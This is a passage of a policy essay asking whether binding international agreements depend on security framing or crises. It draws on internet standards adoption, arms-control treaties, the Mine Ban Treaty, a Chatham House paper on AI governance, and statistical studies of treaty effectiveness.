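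The internet's common protocols, TCP/IP, therefore began with a military order during the Cold War. But the order applied only to the Defense Department's own network, so it cannot explain why everyone else followed. Many governments, including the American one, preferred a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which official standards bodies had designed. From 1990, US federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment. But TCP/IP already worked, came free with popular software and connected its users to more people, so buyers kept choosing it, and the US government dropped the OSI requirement in 1995.

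### Rules that cost the adopter

Engineers have had much less success with practices that cost a network money and mainly help other networks. The table gives recent figures for four such practices. The figures for IPv6, the newer address system, come from Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026) and *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The routing figures come from APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) and an APNIC presentation. The last figure comes from *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

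| Practice | Who gains when one more network adopts it | Adoption in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using newer, longer addresses (IPv6) | Networks short of addresses, and everyone once the old system can close | 50% of Google's users, or 42% of all users by APNIC's estimate |
| Signing a record of which network may announce one's addresses | The signer, if other networks check the record | 60.3% of routes to older addresses |
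| Rejecting announcements that contradict a signed record | The adopter's customers and the rightful holder of the addresses | 26.6% of users worldwide |
| Blocking outgoing packets with a forged sender's address | Mostly other networks | 11.0% of tested networks with older addresses, consistently |

Forged addresses are the clearest case of a cooperation problem. An attacker can send thousands of servers small requests that give the victim's address as the sender's, and the servers overwhelm the victim with replies. The attacker's internet provider could stop this by dropping any packet whose source address does not belong to the customer who sent it. The IETF has recommended this filtering since 2000 in BCP 38.

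Many operators ignore the advice because most of the benefit of filtering goes to others. Suppose there are 100 identical operators, and each one that filters spends $200,000 to prevent $1 million of damage that would have been spread evenly across all 100. Its own share of the benefit is $10,000, so it loses $190,000. If all 100 filtered, each would be $800,000 better off than if none did, but whatever the others do, each saves $190,000 by not filtering.

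Measurements of filtering are poor. Some of Wang and colleagues' methods can detect only networks that fail to filter, so their figure of 11 percent is probably too low. Among networks with the newer addresses, they found consistent filtering in 80.5 percent, but that sample was small and came from volunteers testing their own networks. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, also relied on volunteers. They found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let forged packets out, and that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade.

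Appeals to operators' goodwill did little. Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private warnings to networks that had failed the test, with no visible effect on outgoing filtering. When they began naming such networks on operators' mailing lists, the repairs they detected doubled to about 21 a month, but for every repaired block of addresses, more than 12 showed no sign of repair. Some operators had publicly pledged to filter as members of MANRS, a routing security initiative. In tests probably run by visitors, 25 percent of members' networks allowed forgery, compared with 22 percent of networks in general. The US National Science Foundation encouraged applicants for network grants to address filtering, also with no observable effect.

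Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020), who studied 334 internet providers, also blame a mismatch between who pays and who benefits. But that cannot be the whole explanation. Blocking incoming packets that falsely claim to come from inside a network protects that network itself, yet two-thirds of the networks with older addresses that Wang and colleagues tested showed no sign of doing this.

Many operators lack the time or knowledge to set up filters and keep them accurate. Luckie and colleagues therefore argue that equipment makers should switch filtering on by default. In the example, if default filtering cut an operator's cost from $200,000 to $5,000, filtering would be worth the cost even without an agreement, because the operator's own share of the benefit is $10,000.

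The problem has also persisted despite repeated attacks. In 2018 an attack of this kind sent 1.35 terabits of data per second at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The US Department of Homeland Security had already funded work to promote filtering. In a report on that work, CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego, called forged addresses a "long-standing threat" to critical American communications infrastructure. This is the language of national security, but a line in a project report carries far less weight than a president declaring an emergency. A stronger security framing might still work, but damaging events and talk of threats to infrastructure have not been enough so far.

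### Secure routing and longer addresses

Routing has a similar weakness, because networks originally accepted any route that a neighbouring network announced. In 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to the site. The announcement spread abroad, and YouTube went offline for much of the world for about two hours.

In the main defence, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce them, and other networks check announcements against it and reject any that contradict it. Signing takes little effort, but APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) notes that it offers little protection unless other networks check. Checking takes more effort, though it also protects a network's own customers from being sent to the wrong place.

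Signing has spread quickly. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reports that signed records first covered a majority of routes to older addresses in May 2024. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage rose from 66 to 91 percent in three months in Indonesia, and from 4 to 81 percent in less than a year in China. Worldwide coverage was 67 percent in June 2026, according to data from the network operator Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

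Checking is far less even across regions. About 61 percent of users in the North American registry's region are on networks that reject false announcements, compared with 13 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. The signed records also cover only the network where a route begins, so an attacker can still falsify the path. Operators have started to publish records that would help expose false paths, but only about 0.5 percent of networks had done so by early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

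Networks have made more progress on secure routing than on filtering forged addresses, probably because those that adopt secure routing get more of the benefit themselves. When a few large carriers reject false announcements, every network that has signed its addresses becomes safer, which gives others a reason to sign.

The move to longer addresses is slow for a different reason. The older system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the global reserve ran out in 2011. Engineers published its replacement, IPv6, in 1995, but a machine that uses only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6. So an operator that adopts IPv6 must keep paying for IPv4 or for a way to translate between the two. Meanwhile, older companies can avoid the shortage by having many customers share a single address.

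APNIC denies that this slow progress is a failure. It argues that companies that had invested heavily in IPv4 had good reason to get their money's worth, while newcomers such as Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator, found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start. APNIC writes that the internet "is not a 'command economy'". This fairly explains each company's choice, but getting half of Google's users onto IPv6 took three decades. In 1983 the Defense Department moved the whole ARPANET to a new protocol in about a year, although it had only a few hundred computers to move and had the authority to cut them off.

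The move to IPv6 is therefore closer to a coordination problem with high switching costs than to a cooperation problem. Nobody can free-ride on other people's use of IPv6 by staying on IPv4 forever. The transition is still incomplete, so even a coordination problem can take decades to solve when no one has the authority to set a date for the switch.

### The split at Dubai

Governments have tried to give the internet more formal rules. In December 2012, 151 members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Some wanted the treaty to cover cybersecurity, spam and internet names. Russia, China and several Arab states drafted a text that would have given governments the right to manage naming and addressing themselves.

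According to Pepper and Sharp, two employees of the network equipment maker Cisco, the United States, Britain and others kept any explicit mention of the internet out of the treaty, and a proposed article on security shrank to a general duty to protect networks from technical harm. They write that supporters of a larger role for governments obtained only a nonbinding resolution on the internet.

The conference split over a late proposal to give states a right of access to international telecommunications. The proposal began with Sudan and Cuba, both under American sanctions. Iran called for a vote, and a majority approved the text. The United States, Britain, Sweden and others then announced that they would not sign. IP-Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012) reported that 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed. By contrast, 112 countries had signed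 the 1988 treaty immediately, according to the ITU.

The Dubai conference gives limited support to the claim that security framing obstructs agreement. The security proposals deepened distrust because several governments suspected others of wanting a legal excuse for censorship. But the vote that ended the conference concerned sanctions and access, and Pepper and Sharp think many of the countries that refused to sign the treaty might have signed without that vote. Signatories and non-signatories continued to exchange internet traffic afterwards, since their connections had never depended on the treaty.

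### The end of American stewardship

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Foreign governments had long resented this, and their distrust grew in 2013 after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. In March 2014, the department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN's users could agree on a replacement that no government controlled.

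Opponents of the transition framed it as a security threat. According to the Office of Senator Cruz's *National Security Leaders Oppose Obama's Oct. 1 Internet Handover*, 77 figures from national security, cybersecurity and industry asked the Pentagon to intervene against a plan that would hand power to Russia, China and Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* recounts that critics in Congress feared hostile governments or the United Nations would gain influence over the internet. Four states sued to stop the transition, but a federal court in Texas refused, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

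This was a real but small concession by a great power. Strickling (2016), the official responsible, assured Congress that no one could change .mil or .gov without American approval. According to NTIA (2016), the Commerce Department agency that had overseen the work, Verisign, an American company, continued to maintain the root zone file, now under a contract with ICANN. ICANN is still subject to California law.

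Snowden's disclosures probably affected the timing of the transition, and defenders of the wide necessity claim could treat them as the crisis behind it. But NTIA described the transition as the last step in a privatization policy that three administrations had supported since the 1990s. The officials who carried it out argued that it would keep the internet stable and outside government control, and did not claim that anyone's survival depended on it.

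### Ukraine's request to cut off Russia

The next test came on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN for strict sanctions against Russia. He wanted it to revoke Russia's national domains and the certificates that secure sites within them, and to shut down root servers on Russian territory.

ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2022), refused two days later. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting against one country at another's request would permanently damage trust in the system (quoted in Domain Incite, *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*). The European registry, RIPE NCC, which had received a request to revoke Russian organizations' addresses, also declared itself neutral.

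Both organizations had practical reasons to refuse. Experts whom Lischewski cites pointed out that cutting off Russia would have left its citizens with little besides state propaganda. It might also have encouraged other governments to build separate networks. ICANN's power is also fragile. Twelve organizations run the root servers, and networks consult those servers by choice. If enough networks stopped trusting ICANN's list, they could use another.

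In the Copenhagen School's terms, Ukraine framed its request as a security matter and its audience rejected that framing, although the danger to Ukraine was real. *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*, a later article by the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, accused the European registry of serving Russian occupation authorities in breach of EU sanctions. The article gives one side's account of a legal dispute.

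ICANN's refusal also shows a limit of self-enforcing standards. A network cuts itself off if it abandons the common protocols, but it can be used to attack its neighbours and stay connected as long as it follows them. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's members or the FAA, ICANN holds its system together by declining to use exclusion as a punishment.

### Mass surveillance as an attack

Engineers came closer to a security framing in their response to Snowden's disclosures. In May 2014 the IETF published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* uses "attack" in a technical sense that implies nothing about the motives of those monitoring. Under the RFC, designers should make mass surveillance harder where they can.

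RFC 7258 led to ordinary engineering work. Working groups considered surveillance when they wrote protocols, much as they already considered speed or reliability, and they followed their usual procedures. Encryption was already spreading, and Firefox users went from loading about 40 percent of web pages over encrypted connections at the end of 2015 to more than 80 percent five years later. RFC 7258 probably contributed less to this increase than free certificates and Google's decision to label unencrypted sites "not secure" in its browser. Free certificates made encryption cheaper for websites, and the label gave them a reason not to go without it. Nobody has created similar incentives for filtering forged addresses.

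Encryption restricts states' ability to read traffic in bulk, which they value. Engineers and companies imposed this restriction without governments' agreement, and some governments still oppose strong encryption.

### Whether any of this limits a dangerous capability

The common protocols are binding in practice, and they imposed commercial losses, though they did not require any army to give up weapons. Computer makers lost the advantage of private protocols that tied customers to their machines, and telephone companies in many poorer countries lost income from international calls as traffic moved online.

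Governments have become much more capable of attacking one another through the internet, using the same protocols as everyone else. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in this way, but they made the rule voluntary. The internet therefore shows that people can solve coordination problems without emergency framing, but it does not refute the claim that binding cooperation on dangerous technologies requires such framing.

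The filtering of forged addresses is a closer comparison, because it would remove one method of attack but would cost most operators more than they got back. After 25 years, still no global rule requires it. This fits what a supporter of emergency framing would predict, but it is weak evidence that only fear would work, because governments have never seriously tried ordinary remedies such as making operators liable for attacks or refusing to buy equipment that ships with filtering switched off.

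## Agreements that followed security framing or a crisis

Governments have appealed to survival far more often in arms control than in managing networks, with very uneven results. The talks on atomic energy produced no limits, despite a recent catastrophe and repeated warnings about the end of civilization. The Biological Weapons Convention was a complete ban, but the Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly violated it for almost two decades.

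### International control of atomic energy

Physicists warned political leaders about the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the danger with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt in August. By the end of 1945, groups of American scientists were campaigning for international control, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had endorsed it, and Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject.

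Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a frightening technology can turn proposals that would normally look naive into official policy. In March 1946, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international body take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch added punishment for violations when he presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

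Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), began with humanity securitization, presenting the danger as a threat to all humankind. He told the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" and represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments. He proposed an authority that would own or manage every activity that could threaten world security, control uranium from the mine onwards, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. This would simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant that the authority did not run would be evidence of cheating. He estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, so punishment could not wait for a long debate. This was one of his reasons for opposing a veto.

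Baruch also made a national security argument in the same speech. He said that a country needed "a guarantee of safety" before it gave up a winning weapon, so the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working. According to the Department of Energy, American officials also believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe while American troops were going home. Under the plan, Moscow would have to admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly in October that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly, and warned that other countries could answer atomic bombs with their own.

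Soviet records show how little the talks affected Stalin's plans. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that his side appeared to oppose any verification. Molotov then proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said some 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

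Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. The two governments wanted different things, they had distrusted each other since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost any hope it once had in international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports another lesson that the researcher Boudreaux draws from the plan, which is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

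The outcome fits Sears's theory, but it is weaker evidence that rhetoric made the difference, because Stalin gave his order ten months before Baruch spoke. The case does show that humanity securitization is not sufficient for a binding limit, even soon after a catastrophe, though it could still be necessary.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

For years, diplomats discussed biological and chemical weapons together without making progress. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Soviet Union and many nonaligned countries objected. According to the NTI, an American research group on weapons of mass destruction, they argued that earlier agreements had treated the two kinds of weapon together and that a separate ban might speed up the chemical arms race.

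On 25 November 1969, US President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. He warned that they could cause global epidemics and that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction. The Soviet Union later accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the two countries submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The convention bans biological weapons "for the sake of all mankind", according to its preamble.

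Nixon's government also had ordinary strategic reasons to support the ban, although it looks like a success for humanity securitization. Its officials had concluded that germs were unreliable on the battlefield and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to build, so a ban suited a country that already had nuclear weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the American government decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not anyone signed a treaty. As in the ozone talks, the American government expected to gain from its own restraint.

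The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding, but nobody checks compliance. Britain's first draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate an alleged biological attack, but the American and Soviet text left this out. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Otherwise, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), members consult each other and share information voluntarily.

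The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The convention's procedures had not detected the programme when defectors began describing it to British and American officials in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

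Governments began negotiating a system of inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn companies' secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025) think a stronger treaty would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, and see little chance of one soon.

Belfield's doubt that the convention was a success therefore seems justified. It created a legal duty, and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. But the United States gave up weapons it had already decided to abandon, and the Soviet Union gave up none. The warnings about epidemics may have helped produce a ban, but they did not persuade either superpower to accept inspectors.

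### Treaties with inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better example for supporters of emergency framing. Its preamble cites the devastation that nuclear war would bring to all mankind, and governments negotiated it in the years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

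Some of these countries gave up the option of nuclear weapons after seriously considering it. Sweden had done years of research towards a bomb, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan.

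The treaty put the heaviest limits on countries that did not have the weapon. The five recognized nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and the United States and the Soviet Union benefited from preventing other countries from acquiring the weapon. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspections can also miss violations. Inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish it.

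The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, goes further because it applies the same ban to every member. It followed Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s, including an attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja that killed thousands of people. A permanent organization in The Hague inspects chemical plants and supervises the destruction of weapons. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes.

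The convention also bars members from trading the most sensitive chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies feared losing exports, so they lobbied the Senate to ratify it. Syria committed the main breach. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, but kept some of its chemical weapons and used them again. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, although Russia had protected it in the Security Council for years.

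The preambles to the chemical and biological weapons treaties both refer to excluding a whole class of weapon "for the sake of all mankind", but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Framing cannot explain that difference. By 1993, when the chemical treaty was signed, the Cold War was over, Moscow had allowed foreign inspections of nuclear missiles on its territory, and the chemical industry had helped to design rules it could accept. A chemical arsenal is also harder to hide than a biological one, which a small laboratory can grow from a few vials.

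### Climate change in the Security Council

Britain called the Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007 and presented warming as a threat to international peace. Pacific island states compared the danger they faced to guns and bombs. China and many developing countries replied that the Council was the wrong place for the subject, because handling it there would give the five countries with vetoes more power over everyone else's development.

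Britain and its supporters never persuaded that part of the audience. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained. Even if it had passed, the resolution would not have limited any country's emissions.

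Fourteen years of security framing in the UN Security Council produced debates and a few statements on climate change, but no limits on emissions. This shows that a security frame achieves little if a country with a veto rejects it. It doesn't prove that the framing did harm, since the ordinary climate talks also failed to bind the largest emitters. The earlier Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding limits, but only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them.

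### The Mine Ban Treaty

The campaign against landmines won a ban without claiming that the survival of any nation, or of humankind, was in danger. In the 1990s, aid workers, the Red Cross and a coalition of campaign groups publicized how buried mines injured farmers and children, often years after a war had ended. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban within 14 months, and 122 of them signed in December 1997.

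Axworthy described his policy as "human security", which makes the safety of ordinary people the goal, so some scholars might call this a security framing too. But he asked for a treaty of the usual kind and identified no enemy. Doctors had reported a steady toll of casualties for years, and there was no sudden disaster.

Governments negotiated the mine ban treaty outside the UN's disarmament conference, where a single country can block a decision. At the Oslo talks, a two-thirds vote could settle a disputed point. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, did not get one and stayed out. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, though the treaty relies mostly on their own annual reports and on monitoring by campaigners to check compliance.

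The Mine Ban Treaty is a counterexample even to the wide version of the claim, that binding cooperation requires either security framing or a crisis. Britain, France, Italy and others accepted a legal duty to destroy weapons they owned, without security framing or a single crisis. The counterexample is limited because few of the original members expected to need mines soon, and most states that did expect to need them refused to join.

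In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia, and all five had left by February 2026. Humanitarian framing had won the ban on antipersonnel mines, but these countries abandoned it once they treated the mines as a matter of national security. Members are most likely to stay in such a treaty while they feel safe.

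### The argument that AI needs a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which Chatham House published in March, makes the most direct recent argument that cooperation may have to wait for a disaster. It argues that rapid progress on international AI rules may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. The paper does not call a crisis desirable, but it recommends ways to prepare for one.

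According to the paper, ordinary diplomacy cannot break the present deadlock. The United States prefers to shield its companies from regulation, China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential models, and other countries want access to the technology more than they want limits on it. A crisis could change this by shortening the time for decisions, weakening the people who can normally block them, and making cooperation look necessary.

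Whether a crisis leads to anything lasting depends on four conditions. Leaders must present it as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure. Someone must have enough accepted authority to act quickly. Institutions or procedures must already exist through which governments can carry out decisions. Finally, enough of those involved must gain from keeping the new rules once attention fades.

The paper's best case is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. In a clear example of a weakened veto, the US House of Representatives rejected a bank rescue on 29 September 2008, then passed a revised version four days later, after share prices had plunged. The Group of 20 became the main forum for international economic policy, and governments created the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks. Regulators also agreed on Basel III, a set of rules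 on how much capital banks must hold against losses.

The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers for ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web address that the software checked. Afterwards, Britain centralized its response to such attacks.

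The paper presents COVID-19 as a warning. Official figures put the deaths at more than seven million, and estimates of the full toll range from about 19 million to 36 million. Governments competed for vaccines, argued over where the virus came from and mostly acted alone. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that its guidance on the most important points is missing or nonbinding.

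Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that what a crisis produces depends largely on earlier preparation. The financial crisis strengthened central banks and other bodies that already existed. WannaCry led to little international action because no organization was responsible for responding to it, and the World Health Organization was too weak to take charge of the pandemic. Chatham House therefore advises governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable and practise their response.

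### Whether the crisis rules bind

Basel III does not legally bind states to one another. Central banks and regulators, rather than governments, agreed on it through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose decisions have no legal force under its charter. The Financial Stability Board's charter likewise creates no legal rights or duties. Wilkinson and colleagues write only that most major financial centres follow Basel III, which is accurate, but they also present it as evidence for "durable governance regimes".

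Basel III becomes law when a country writes it into its own rules, which that country can later change. Regulators had set January 2023 as the start date for the last part of the package, but the European Union, Britain and the United States all missed it without breaching any treaty. Countries still face some pressure to comply because the Basel Committee publishes reviews of its members' rules and investors distrust banks with too little capital. In practice, Basel III binds some countries fairly well, much as shared technical standards do, but a government can weaken it when its banks complain.

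WannaCry produced no binding rule between states. The paper says the attack clarified that hospitals and similar services are off-limits, but the voluntary norm on critical infrastructure dates from 2015, before the attack, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. Six weeks after WannaCry, other malicious software spread from Ukraine around the world and did even more damage. Western governments blamed it on Russia's military.

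The record on COVID-19 is slightly better than the paper suggests. In 2024, governments amended the legally binding International Health Regulations. But they had already rewritten those regulations in 2005, after an outbreak of SARS, a related disease, and then ignored parts of them in 2020.

The Chernobyl disaster, which the paper mentions only in passing, led to binding law. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted two conventions at the IAEA, one requiring countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours and the other on emergency help. The negotiators could build on guidelines the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Governments turned these voluntary guidelines into treaties within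 five months of the accident, which strongly supports both the paper's point about preparation and the advantage claim.

But neither of the two 1986 conventions limits how a country builds or runs a reactor. Governments agreed on general safety duties in 1994, in a convention that relies on members reviewing one another's reports rather than on inspectors with the power to close a plant. No country had to give up a reactor or a military advantage. The 1986 conventions were also easy to agree on, since every country wants to hear about its neighbours' accidents.

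A larger problem with the proposed mechanism is that the paper's clearest examples of weakened vetoes come from inside countries, where a legislature, central bank or national agency could override opponents. As Sears stressed, no one has that authority over states. An emergency can make a government more willing to agree, but it does not remove Russia's veto in the Security Council or force Washington to accept inspectors in its companies' laboratories. The Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, the paper's own model of a treaty drafted in advance, took effect without a sudden crisis, which suggests that preparation can sometimes work on its own.

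### The cases side by side

| Case | Who presented what as a threat to whom | What governments agreed | Legally binding between states | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1942–46 | Scientists and American officials: atomic war, to humankind. Each superpower: the other, to itself | A UN commission, but no limits | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The United States and others: germ warfare, to humankind | A ban on making and keeping the weapons | Yes | No |
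| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The superpowers and others: nuclear war, to humankind | Most states give up the weapon, while five keep it | Yes | Yes, in states without the weapon |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Member states: chemical warfare, to humankind | A ban and the destruction of stocks | Yes | Yes |
| Climate in the Security Council, since 2007 | Britain and island states: warming, to peace and to island nations | Statements, but no limits | No | No |
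| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Campaigners and Canada: mines, to civilians, with no claim about national survival | A ban and the destruction of stocks | Yes, on members | Mostly by members' own reports |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Governments: radiation, to people in neighbouring countries | Duties to report accidents and help, and later general safety duties | Yes | Only by reviews of members' reports |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Governments and central banks: bank failures, to the world economy | Basel III and the Financial Stability Board | No | By reviews of national rules |
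| WannaCry, 2017 | Governments and experts: malicious software, to hospitals and other services | No new rule | No | No |
| COVID-19, 2020–25 | Health officials: the virus, to everyone. British ministers: the virus, to national security | Amended health regulations and a Pandemic Agreement | The regulations are; the agreement was not yet in force when adopted | Very little |

The table cannot show how often emergency framing or a crisis leads to an agreement, because the cases are well known partly for their outcomes. Suppose eight of ten safety treaties followed a disaster, and 200 comparable disasters occurred in the same period. Disasters would seem nearly essential to getting a treaty, but only 4 percent of them would have led to one, so the next disaster probably would not.

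Researchers seldom study crises that produced nothing, since there is no agreement to write about. Unlike most, Wilkinson and colleagues included a failure, COVID-19, but they chose their three cases for variety rather than from a list of all crises. Wasil and colleagues examined only arrangements that governments had concluded. Sears deliberately studied failures, but he had only three cases.

How much a crisis appears to matter depends on which cases a researcher examines. Governments adopted binding conventions within months of the Chernobyl disaster. The same agency and those conventions were already in place when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required countries to apply stricter safety goals to new reactors and use them as a guide for improving old ones. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in February 2015 governments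 settled for a non-binding declaration. In India, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in December 1984. Nine years later, governments adopted a convention on major industrial accidents, which only about 20 countries have ratified. To estimate the effect of crises, a researcher would have to list disasters and warnings without regard to their outcomes, then count how many led to a limit.

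## Treaty statistics and framing experiments

Well-known treaties are a poor sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. Some researchers have therefore pooled statistical evaluations of many treaties. Others have run experiments that randomly assign participants to read different descriptions of the same danger.

### Which treaties have measurable effects

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic attempt to pool the evidence on treaties' effects. Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu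 Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

These studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and economic growth, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 and an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 both score 2. A high score is a sign that an effect exists, but not that it is large.

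Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In some cases, outcomes worsened. Child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, whereas the main postwar trade agreement was associated with a fall. But a missing effect can also reflect weak evidence. Poirier and Hoffman accept in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that researchers have not studied some of these treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit.

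Enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because members already wanted what those treaties offered.

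The finding on enforcement fits the case histories. The ozone treaty had a trade measure, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention could do little more than complain about the Soviet programme. Poirier's definition may still leave out some effective pressure. An American regulator acting on its own imposed the penalty that led Mexico to change its aviation laws, and no treaty backs the internet's common protocols.

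Other findings fit the cases less well. Treaties from small forums, with fewer than about five countries, seemed to do better than those with hundreds of members, and studies found larger effects around signing than after a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large forums weaken a text to reach consensus, and that the attention surrounding negotiations may matter more than the law that follows. The Montreal Protocol fits neither finding, since it gained almost every country as a member and became stricter after signing.

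The poor results of security treaties are weak evidence against emergency framing. Although appeals to survival are especially common in arms control, a weapons treaty can come out of routine bargaining and a chemicals treaty can follow a panic. The necessity claim is also about whether governments agree in the first place, but the pooled studies cover only concluded treaties and leave out failed negotiations such as the one over the Baruch Plan.

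### How states' choices distort the comparison

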